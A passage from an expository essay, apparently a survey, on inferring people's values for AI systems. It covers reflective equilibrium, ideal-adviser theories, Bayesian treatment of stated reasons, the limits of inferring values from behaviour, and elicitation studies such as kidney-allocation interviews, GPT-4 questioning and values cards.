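In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave the name "reflective equilibrium" to a method Nelson Goodman had earlier described for justifying rules of logic. A person starts with their considered judgements, the ones they make confidently and in good conditions, such as when they are calm and have nothing to gain. They then look for principles that account for these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever seems less credible, and they continue until their principles and judgements agree. *Narrow* equilibrium only requires the person to reconcile their own judgements and principles, while *wide* equilibrium also requires them to consider rival principles and the arguments for them. Any judgement can be revised,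 and a new case can create a conflict at any time.

According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of that person would want for them. In Peter Railton's account (1986), the adviser has full and vivid knowledge of the person and their circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His adviser would want him to want clear fluids. The adviser doesn't need fluids himself, so the test is what he would want Lonnie to want, given Lonnie's actual situation.

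In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a guide to what a very powerful AI should do on behalf of humanity. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky identified three problems. *Spread* is uncertainty about where the extrapolation leads, *muddle* is contradiction within a person's wishes, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He thought it should be easier for people's objections to block an action than for their agreement to cause one.

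Participants in the reconsideration experiments take one small step towards reflective equilibrium, and Benjamin and colleagues appeal to ideal conditions like those Railton describes. All three accounts describe idealised values, meaning what people would value after some stated kind of reflection.

### From "I would conclude this" to "I value this"

The argument for treating idealised values as a person's own has three steps:

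1. With better information and no errors of reasoning, I would rank patient A above patient B.
2. Reflection of that kind would remove mistakes from my present view without replacing the things I care about.
3. What I would conclude from the things I care about, without mistakes, is what I value.

So I value A's getting the kidney more than B's getting it.

In easy cases, the argument for using the revised answer is convincing. Suppose a respondent chose patient A over patient B because A would gain 20 extra years of life, then learns that someone misread the chart and A would gain only 2. They would choose B at once, and it would be absurd for a system to hold them to their original answer.

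In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel disputes the first step for the most ambitious kind of idealisation, which requires a fully informed person. Such a person would have to know what it is like to live each of the lives open to them, and it may be impossible to have all of that knowledge at once. For example, someone who knows of other ways to live cannot experience Amish life as a person who has never known of any alternative does. Perhaps the fully informed person could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but Sobel doubts that such memories would let them compare the lives fairly.

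One reply is that the kidney question doesn't require full information, only more of the relevant kind. Benjamin and colleagues similarly assume that preferences formed closer to ideal conditions deserve more weight, even if nobody ever reaches those conditions. They acknowledge that this can fail. In economics, the theory of the second best shows that when one condition for the best outcome is missing, meeting more of the others can make things worse. For example, a respondent who studies every survival statistic but learns nothing about life on dialysis may then give waiting too little weight. Benjamin and colleagues found no sign of such reversals within a session, but their students were choosing between investments.

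Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asks why the adviser's opinion should matter to the actual person. Taking in so much information might require a different personality, with different concerns. The adviser would then be a well-informed stranger, and step 2 would be false. Railton can reply that the adviser considers what to want for the person as they actually are. But what an adviser wants for someone depends on what the adviser cares about, so the worry remains.

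Rosati later proposed that ideal conditions have authority over a person only if that person, thinking in an ordinary way, would accept them as the right conditions for deciding what to care about. Most people would accept having a misread chart corrected, but fewer would accept the verdict of a version of themselves who had spent a thousand years thinking about kidneys. A learner can apply this condition by asking people which kinds of reflection they would trust.

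In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that no procedure has special authority to reveal a person's values. The person could think alone for a year, debate with critics, or become far more intelligent, and might reach different conclusions each way. Choosing between these procedures requires values, which the procedure was meant to supply. Asking the versions of the person who would emerge from them doesn't help, since each might favour the procedure that produced it. Carlsmith concludes that people can make mistakes relative to what they already value, and can decide to treat the results of some process as authoritative, but that there may be no further fact about what they "really" value.

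One response is to rely only on conclusions that every reasonable procedure would reach, which is similar in purpose to Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement between people. This works well for the misread chart, since thinking alone, debating and becoming more intelligent would all lead the respondent to correct the mistake. It also works for a person who forgot that B had been waiting. It doesn't help when reasonable procedures disagree, which is most likely in hard cases.

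### Three patients, two conclusions

Disagreement of this kind doesn't require exotic procedures. Add a third patient, C, to the original two:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 7 |

Suppose the respondent sincerely holds three commitments:

- **Large gains:** a patient who would gain at least 10 more years than another should get the kidney.
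- **Small gains:** if two patients' gains differ by 5 years or less, the one who has waited longer should get it.
- **Transitivity:** if one patient has a better claim than a second, and the second has a better claim than a third, then the first has a better claim than the third.

These commitments can't all be right. The commitment about small gains puts B above C and C above A, so by transitivity B is above A. But A would gain 10 more years than B, so the commitment about large gains puts A above B.

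In two hypothetical interviews, the interviewer asks about one thing at a time, offers no opinion and lets the respondent revise anything. The respondent tends to keep what they have already decided, like most people in the study by Stanley and colleagues.

The first interview starts with A and B, and the respondent chooses A. They also agree that claims should be transitive. The interviewer then introduces C and points out that the commitment about small gains would put B above A. The respondent has already put A first, so they give up that commitment and conclude that even 5 years of life should outweigh 3 years of waiting. Their final ranking is A, C, B.

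The second interview starts with B and C, and the respondent chooses B because the difference in years is small. They choose C over A for the same reason. They agree that claims should be transitive, so they conclude that B should come before A. When the interviewer points out that A would gain 10 more years than B, the respondent gives up the commitment about large gains. Their final ranking is B, C, A.

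Each ranking is coherent, and the respondent could defend either one. Nobody lied to them or left out a relevant fact. A learner that fitted a weighted sum to the results would also find nothing wrong. If *w* is the weight on a year of life and *v* is the weight on a year of waiting, then

score(A) − score(C) = score(C) − score(B) = 5*w* − 3*v*

The ranking is A, C, B if a year of waiting counts for less than 5/3, or about 1.67, years of life, and B, C, A if it counts for more. Before the interviews, the respondent had no exchange rate that fitted all their commitments. Each interview left them on one side of 1.67, and a learner that had conducted only one would have no way of knowing about the other. (An interview that left transitivity until last might have led the respondent to give that up instead, an option that the philosopher Larry Temkin takes seriously.)

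The interviewer could instead present all three commitments together and ask which one the respondent would give up. This is fairer, but the respondent still has to think about them in some order. If one commitment clearly matters least to them, they should give it up in both interviews, since they could reopen any earlier answer. Agreement between the interviews would therefore be good evidence that the respondent's values favour one ranking. If the interviews disagree, the respondent has used reflection to settle a question that their values had left open. They are entitled to do so, but a system should not report the result as something they had valued all along.

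### Telling learning from persuasion

People can change their minds for reasons that have little to do with the case, such as the order of the questions, a wish to please or which argument they heard last, even when the questioner isn't trying to influence them. This is mere persuasion, whereas learning means revising an answer because of a fact or consideration that the person accepts as relevant. Several signs can help distinguish learning from persuasion, though none is reliable alone.

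A learner can wait a few weeks and ask about new patients without reminding the person of their revision. If the old pattern returns, as it partly did among the Cornell students, the revision was probably superficial. But even a lasting revision may have come from something other than good reasoning. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used a choice-blindness trick to make people believe they had given different answers to political questions. Their attitudes moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still detectable a week later.

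The learner can also present arguments against the revised answer. People resist arguments against almost anything they have decided, so it proves little if they keep the new answer after a few objections. A better test is to give the person a case for their *old* answer that is as strong as the one that changed their mind. Making the two cases equally strong is difficult, as Benjamin and colleagues note about earlier experiments that presented arguments for and against a principle. The learner could vary who gives each argument and which comes last, and see whether the person still reaches the same conclusion.

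Another sign is whether the person revises selectively. The Cornell students changed many conflicting choices and almost no matching ones, as they should if they were learning. A learner could also borrow the idea of control rules by occasionally suggesting a principle that hardly anyone would accept, such as giving the kidney to whoever would gain *fewer* years. If the person changes their answers to fit that too, their other revisions are weak evidence of their values.

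Asking people how confident they are is less useful. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 people, found that low confidence often did not mean that someone thought they could have chosen better. Some were only unsure how a gamble would turn out, and others found the options nearly equal. High confidence does not show that a choice is sound either, because people often hold misconceptions confidently. A respondent who feels surer after reflection may have learned something or may only have been swayed by a well-delivered argument.

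The most informative check may be to tell the person how their revision happened. For the respondent in the first interview, this would mean explaining that they began with A and B, and that beginning with B and C might have led them to favour B. If they reply, "Then I don't know what I think," the learner should treat the conflict as unresolved. If they say that saving ten years of life was what mattered to them all along, and can explain why the order makes no difference, the revision has better support. Someone who changed their answer after finding they had misread a chart would pass easily. The philosopher John Christman (1991) proposed a similar condition for autonomy, that a person would not have resisted the development of a desire if they had paid attention to how it was happening.

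This check can also fail, because someone who has lost their old values may be glad to be rid of them. A person converted by a skilled advocate, for example, will often approve of the conversion. The learner can guard against this by also asking the person, before reflection begins, which kinds of influence they would want to be able to change their mind. They might welcome new facts, accounts from patients and evidence that they have contradicted themselves, but not a long conversation with a persuasive machine. If the revision came about in a way that the person had accepted beforehand, and they still accept it afterwards, it has the approval of both their earlier and later selves.

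A system that acts for an unconscious patient can't ask the patient more questions, so it has to make these checks while the patient can still answer. It also has to keep the original answer in case the revised one fails the checks.

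## How a learner should weigh an answer and its reasons

A learner can rarely be certain that an answer is settled, that a reason is the real one, or that a revision was an improvement. It can still use all three by treating the answer and the reason as two observations of the person's values, which it can't see directly. To do this, it needs an observation model, which is an assumption about how likely each answer or reason is given those values.

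The Bradley-Terry formula is an observation model for choices. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) argues that the same approach works for many other kinds of evidence. A person who demonstrates a task to a robot, pushes it away or turns it off has in effect chosen to do that rather than something else, and some goals make that choice more likely than others. Stating a reason is also a choice in this sense, since the person could have said something else.

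### An answer and then a reason

Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the person cares mainly about years gained or mainly about waiting time, and gives them even odds. The person picks patient A, who would gain more years but has waited less. The observation model gives this choice a probability of 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.3 under the second. By Bayes' rule,

P(years | A) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

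The person then adds, "She has more life ahead." If the reason is genuine, meaning it comes from their values, they would give it with probability 0.9 if they care mainly about years and 0.1 if they care mainly about waiting. If it is a rationalisation, they would give it with probability 0.6 in either case, because A's extra years are the obvious thing to mention in A's favour.

Let *g* be the learner's probability that the reason is genuine. Then

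- P(reason | years) = 0.9*g* + 0.6(1 − *g*)
- P(reason | waiting) = 0.1*g* + 0.6(1 − *g*)

After the choice, the odds in favour of years are 0.8 to 0.3, or 2.67 to 1. The reason multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two probabilities above:

| Is the reason genuine? | Ratio | New odds | P(years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surely (*g* = 1) | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 24 to 1 | 0.96 |
| Even odds (*g* = 0.5) | 0.75 / 0.35 = 2.14 | 5.7 to 1 | 0.85 |
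| Surely not (*g* = 0) | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 | 2.67 to 1 | 0.73 |

A rationalisation therefore doesn't change the learner's estimate of the person's values, while a reason that may be a rationalisation still provides some evidence. The learner doesn't have to decide whether to believe the person. It also learns very little about *g* from a reason this obvious. If its estimate of *g* started at 0.5, it should now be 0.53.

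The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to rationalise, whatever they value. However, someone who cares mainly about waiting but chose A may have more need of an excuse. If people who care about years give genuine reasons 70% of the time, and people who care about waiting do so 30% of the time, the result is 0.83 instead of 0.85.

### A second case to test the reason

The learner could ask whether that was the real reason, but the reply would have the same weakness as the reason itself. Another choice is a better test. The new case should again set years gained against waiting time, and it should also separate years gained from anything else the person might have meant. "More life ahead" could have been a way of saying that A is young, for example. So the learner might offer this pair, in which D has a second illness that limits the benefit of a transplant:

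| Patient | Age | Years of life gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 62 | 15 | 1 |
| D | 35 | 7 | 6 |

Someone who cares about years gained should favour C, while someone who cares about waiting or feels for the young should favour D. The learner shouldn't remind the person of the earlier reason, because they may stick to it just to seem consistent.

Suppose the probability of choosing C is 0.8 for people who care mainly about years and 0.2 for people who care mainly about waiting. The learner's probability that this person cares mainly about years then becomes:

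| Is the earlier reason genuine? | Before the second case | If they pick C | If they pick D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surely | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Even odds | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Surely not | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

The learner's trust in the reason matters most when the person's words and choices disagree. A learner that trusted the reason completely would remain fairly confident even after the person chose D. With only two hypotheses, it would also treat that choice as evidence that the person values waiting time, even though the person may have chosen D because D is young. It should add youth as a third hypothesis and then test a pair where the younger patient has waited less.

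Including some random cases is a sensible precaution, because a learner can reliably pick out the most informative cases only if its model is roughly right. Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose moral preferences changed partway through the questions. When the change was drastic and the patients in the cases had many features, questions that a program had chosen for their informativeness did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse. The chosen questions also had no advantage when the program's model was very different from the way the simulated people decided.

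### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

The figures of 0.8 and 0.3 assume that people tend to choose what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that no amount of observed behaviour can justify this assumption.

One way to model a person is as a pair (*p*, *R*). *R* is a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation. *p* is a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, *p*(*R*), and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Even if a learner knew exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, it could not work out *R*, because any *R* can be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour. The simplest example is a planner that ignores *R* and does what the person does.

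Take someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more years to gain. At least three pairs fit:

- They value years of life and choose well.
- They want patients to gain *fewer* years, and always choose the option that is worst by their own values.
- They value nothing and choose out of habit.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a person's values and the planner that turns them into behaviour, by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Since applying the planner to the values produces the behaviour, no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a few extra lines can turn a description of the behaviour into an absurd pair, such as "whatever the person does is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and the person picks the highest value".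 The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. A realistic pair is probably longer, because it has to specify details such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that last step but don't prove it, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language. A narrower result needs only the assumption about the language. Reversing both the values and the planner takes very little code, so the exact opposite of a person's values is about as simple as the values themselves. This is enough to show that simplicity can't identify what someone wants.

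Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, and note that different reward functions can explain the same choices even if people are rational. More varied observations can reduce that ambiguity, but they don't necessarily help when we also don't know how rational the person is.

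A system that only predicts choices can use any of the three pairs, because they all make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about physics, where two theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. But a system that acts for an unconscious patient needs the right pair, because the second would have it do the opposite of the first.

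### Whether reasons get round the problem

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which examining how someone reasons seems to help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting as if he has that pair. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he will. The two goals are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call.

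If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it calculated the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only by assuming that a variable labelled "chance of winning" stood for that. A learner reading a reasoning trace likewise has to assume that the words reflect the values they seem to.

Speech is behaviour, so the result applies to it too. Someone who wants patients to gain fewer years, but always chooses against their own values and misreports them, would also pick A and say "She has more life ahead." To rule this out, the learner has to assume that **people are more likely to give a consideration as their reason if they value it than if they don't**. In the worked example, this is the assumption that 0.9 is greater than 0.1. If the designer had swapped the two numbers, a reason that was surely genuine would have lowered the probability of "years"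 from 0.73 to 0.23.

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption of this kind normative, because observation alone can't supply it. In his post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers whether a system could learn it from statements that people have labelled as honest or misleading, but objects that this is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". He suggests starting from signs that people already use to tell values from mistakes, such as regret. If someone says "I shouldn't have done that", a learner could assume that the choice went against their values.

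The assumption about reasons is not especially doubtful. Everyone makes it when they try to understand another person, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want. Their result shows that a designer has to build some such assumption into the system, but not that all such assumptions are equally good.

### Checking the assumption

Researchers can test how closely people's reasons match their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine features, and then report how much each feature had mattered. They compared each person's reports with the weights that best fitted that person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Excluding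 people who had relied on a single feature lowered the correlation only slightly. Earlier studies typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*.

Morris and colleagues also included the comparison missing from the kidney studies: they showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for guessing the weights accurately. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, who probably had some private knowledge of how they had decided. This is a good reason to set *g* well above zero for everyday choices, though *g* may be lower for moral cases, where people have more to be embarrassed about. The participants also described a general pattern over 100 choices, which may be easier than explaining a single choice.

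*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation (2026)* suggests other evidence of how people decide, such as response times, eye movements and the information they look for. A learner could hide each patient's details until the respondent clicks on them. If the respondent chooses A without looking at the years of life, those years can't be the reason.

Interventions like this can reveal biases that observation can't. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user then sees a success rate of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%, and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70% of the time. They prove that when the bias is fixed like this, an observer can't distinguish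 the two users by their actions alone. But if the user has confirmation bias, and so dismisses failures of an option they already believe in, an observer can expose the bias by making that option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user will give up on it, while the biased one will probably keep choosing it. The test doesn't work on someone who only overlooks successes, because that person and an unbiased user would both see only failures.

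All these checks compare one kind of behaviour with another. They can't detect a person who both speaks and chooses against their own values, so the learner has to assume that the person isn't doing this.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

Earlier researchers tried to separate values from mistakes by describing the mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A learner that treats all mistakes as random noise may predict this person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong.

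Their program allows for false beliefs and temptation. It represents temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is how strongly the person discounts the future. If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and will change their mind when the thirtieth day arrives. The program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise, and calculates how probable each is given what the person did.

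In one test, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop on the café trip. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, whereas a model that ignores temptation infers that they prefer doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% chose the café. This slim majority shows only that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, not that either are right about what the person values.

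The program avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by considering only a few kinds of mistake, which don't include always picking the worst option. Even so, several explanations may fit, because a strong liking for the café with strong temptation can look much like a weaker liking with weaker temptation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models (2026)* takes the same approach to choices made by language models and notes that preferences and decision-making flaws can trade off against each other.

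A respondent's reasons could help a learner tell a value from a bias. Suppose a respondent says that drinking shouldn't count against a patient but keeps choosing the patient who drinks less. Those choices fit either explanation. If the respondent adds, "I keep doing that, and I wish I didn't," a learner that assumes regret is informative should lean towards bias as the explanation.

### Models closer to how people decide

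People also take shortcuts that aren't mistakes. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, model a choice in two stages. The person first edits each feature, for example by noting only whether a patient has any dependents and ignoring how many. They then combine the edited features and compare the patients:

P(A) = σ( [h₁(A₁) + h₂(A₂) + …] − [h₁(B₁) + h₂(B₂) + …] )

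Here A₁ is patient A's value on the first feature, h₁ is the person's editing rule for that feature, and σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If every rule multiplies its feature by a fixed weight, the model reduces to a plain weighted sum. One feature can also change the rule for another.

Cousins and colleagues fitted the model to the kidney choices of 55 people from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues. It predicted 90% of choices in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for an ordinary weighted sum. The new model did better on simulated people designed to use shortcuts, with 89% against 85%. The real choices therefore give little reason to prefer either model, even though the two models describe people quite differently. In the new model's fit for one participant, having any dependents mattered much more than having several, and years gained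 counted only for patients without dependents. The weighted sum captured neither pattern.

A learner should check a participant's reason against their other choices. If that participant said "She has more life ahead" about a patient with no dependents, the reason would fit their other choices, but it would be suspect if the patient had three children. A reason can also help the learner choose between models. "I only looked at whether they had kids" is direct evidence for a threshold model, if the person is right about how they decided.

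Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their axioms describe an ideal way of deciding and that people sometimes depart from it. One axiom, for example, is that the order of the two patients shouldn't matter. The model may therefore represent how people would like to decide more than how they actually do. That could make it better suited to a system that acts for someone than to one that predicts their decisions. Future user studies would need to test whether people recognise themselves in these models.

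### Drift, indecision and influence

The two-hypothesis learner assumes that the person's values never change. To allow for drift, it can include a small chance that those values switch from one hypothesis to the other between sessions, which makes older answers count for less. A stated reason such as "I used to think waiting mattered more" is much stronger evidence of a change than a single unexpected choice. The person may also still be learning how to choose well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent (2026)* shows that such a person's behaviour may not reveal how they rank the options they have learned to avoid.

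The learner should include a separate hypothesis that the person is undecided. Under this hypothesis, the person is about equally likely to answer A or B, and about equally likely to make remarks in favour of either. An answer like "A, I suppose, but seven years is a long time" then supports indecision, because it chooses A but offers a consideration in favour of B.

Because the interviewer can influence the answer, the learner has to make the probability of each answer depend on the question as well as on the person's values. If the interviewer has just praised saving the most years of life, many people will mention years of life whatever they care about, so that reason is weaker evidence of their values. The learner therefore needs a record of everything it told the person before they answered. If the conversation may have changed the person's values, the learner also has to represent their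 values before and after it separately.

### When the observation model is wrong

More evidence can make a mistaken learner more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose the person says "more life ahead" in three different cases. A learner that is sure the reasons are genuine multiplies its odds by 9 each time, or 729 in total, on top of what it learns from the choices. If the person was rationalising, the reasons should not have changed the odds at all. Giving each reason a separate 50% chance of being genuine reduces the total to 9.8. But rationalising may be a habit, in which case probably all three reasons are genuine or none are. If the learner assumes this and gives each possibility a 50% chance, the total falls to 4.4.

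*Human irrationality (2021)* found in simulations that using the wrong model of people's irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward because they don't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the person makes ordinary random mistakes concludes that they value the small reward nearly as much as the larger one.

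A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was able to consider. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference (2021)*, a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they have no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits, and a robot concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. At worst, such an error leads the learner to infer the opposite of what the person wants. A similar error could occur in a kidney survey if a respondent never scrolled down to the waiting times.

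Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the learner's model of a person's behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred values. However, their proof relies on a person whose behaviour departs from the model in exactly the situations the learner observes, which is unlikely in practice. They also show that if, roughly, valuing something more never makes a person less likely to choose it, the expected error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model lowers the limit on that expected error.

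That is plausible for most choices but less so for the reasons people give. The more it matters to someone to favour patients of their own religion, the more carefully they may hide it. A guarantee that holds for choices may therefore fail for the reasons given for them.

A learner can't be certain that its observation model is right, so it should check whether its conclusion depends on that model. In the worked example, "years" was ahead after the first answer and reason, with a probability between 0.73 and 0.96 depending on how much the learner trusted the reason. If the person then chose D, the range would be 0.40 to 0.86, so a system acting for them should ask more questions before relying on either hypothesis.

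## Methods that collect reasons, and their results

People's reasons are rarely as simple as "She has more life ahead." For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should get a kidney. Each person imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing new allocation rules. The interviewer asked which facts about a patient should count and which should not. The person then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained the choices aloud.

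For the first pair, a program set two features that the person had just called relevant against each other. The other two pairs were controversial cases from Boerstler and colleagues' study. These participants also disagreed about them, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one pair and 12 in the other.

The researchers kept a transcript of each interview, and two of them independently looked for recurring themes. They did not fit a model to the transcripts or predict any choices, so the interviews are evidence about how people decide but do not test a learning method.

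Half the participants used thresholds or other rules that a plain weighted sum can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and one of them thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. The same person ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it seemed small next to five extra years of life. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

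Four people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while discussing it. One first said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six people expressed uncertainty, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answer. Flanigan and Si's count of 18, apparently from the same interviews, is higher because it includes going back and forth.

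At the end, participants rated five descriptions of how they might have decided, such as going with their gut or choosing the option they would regret least. Many chose "assigning weights to features" as the best match, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Many also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. A designer who asks people to describe their own values may therefore get their views on policy instead.

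### What the choices alone would show

Choice data would capture some of this. Given enough comparisons, a flexible model such as Cousins and colleagues' can learn that someone gives weight to the first dependent but none to any others.

The reason for a threshold is harder to recover from choices. The interviewer had told participants that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and four participants counted waiting time only when it fell in that range. Their choices would show a step at about five years, but not that the step depends on a medical statistic. If better dialysis doubled average survival, a learner with only the choices would still place the step at about five years.

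Participants also valued waiting time for different reasons. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some as years of suffering, and some as a place in a queue that it would be unfair to ignore. All three reasons favour the patient who has waited seven years. But if that patient has stayed in good health throughout, only the concern for fairness still clearly favours them. A learner could discover these differences from participants' choices only if its designer had thought to vary the patients' health.

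Repeated questions might show that someone has started to take working hours into account, but not that the person had been thinking about quality of life. A forced choice also doesn't record that someone wanted more information.

The interviews recorded only three choices per person, which is too few to check whether these reasons produced the choices. Flanigan and Si's priority-aware learning would combine such explanations with more comparisons.

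### Five minutes of questions

A language model can ask the questions in place of an expensive human interviewer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called this generative active task elicitation in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about which articles they liked to read, what a valid email address looks like, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked some participants open-ended questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and invented borderline cases for others to judge.

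Some answers were quite specific. One person thought it wrong to steal bread because the shop was closed, since that would mean damaging the shop. Another accepted stealing to feed a family but objected to stealing bread to get back at the company that made it.

The system stores only the transcript. GPT-4 reads it along with a new situation, then estimates the probability that the person would approve of the theft. An estimate of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the person approves and 0.2 if they disapprove. Li and colleagues measured how much this score improved with each minute of questioning, so a method that learned quickly did better than one that reached the same score later.

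Of the 388 participants, 121 did the bread task. GPT-4 questioned 91 of them, and the other 30 wrote a paragraph about their views. GPT-4 predicted people's answers significantly better after questioning them than with no information about them. Questioning was not significantly better than the paragraph, but with only about 30 people per method, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

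People who wrote paragraphs tended to overestimate how much they had covered. In the bread task, they rated their coverage at 5.4 out of 7 on average before they saw the test situations, and 4.8 afterwards. In the email task, one person wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. An interviewer that presents borderline cases could catch such gaps early.

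Questions can also influence the answers, so Li and colleagues compared how people judged the test situations after an interview and after writing a paragraph. They saw no shift, but they compared the share of each group that said yes, so opposite shifts in different people would cancel out. Participants could also look back at their interview during the test. They were instructed to follow their intuition where it conflicted with the interview, but some may have tried to be consistent with what they had just said.

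These results are for a model from June 2023. Today's models are much more capable and should be better at both choosing questions and predicting answers. None of the newer studies below repeats the bread task, so they don't show how much better.

### Values cards

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to find values that could guide an AI system serving many people. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests that someone might make to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do.

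GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider when replying. If the participant offered a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good it was meant to protect, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. The aim was to find out what the participant pays attention to when making such a choice.

The system stores the result as a *values card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Honesty can become several cards, because one person attends to the limits of their evidence, another to how a listener might misread their words, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are. A card leaves out considerations that are only a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be intimate and open for business, but only the intimacy would go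 on the card. Participants could edit their card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with one.

To compare the values, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser. If most participants said yes, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value. A vote that value A is wiser than value B therefore also counts in favor of value C, if other people have judged C wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues call this whole procedure Moral Graph Elicitation.

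A developer could use the graph to train a model by looking up the highest-ranked value for a situation, rating possible responses by how well they follow that value's card, and training on the ratings. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet done this, so their results are about the graph and not the behaviour of an AI system.

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. The researchers also looked at "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among people who said they had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method brings out expertise. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

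The votes also depend on GPT-4's storytelling, because the researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One could check this by writing an equally good story for the opposite change and showing it to other participants. If those participants also thought the character had become wiser, the votes would reflect the stories more than the values.

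### Whether feeling represented makes a card accurate

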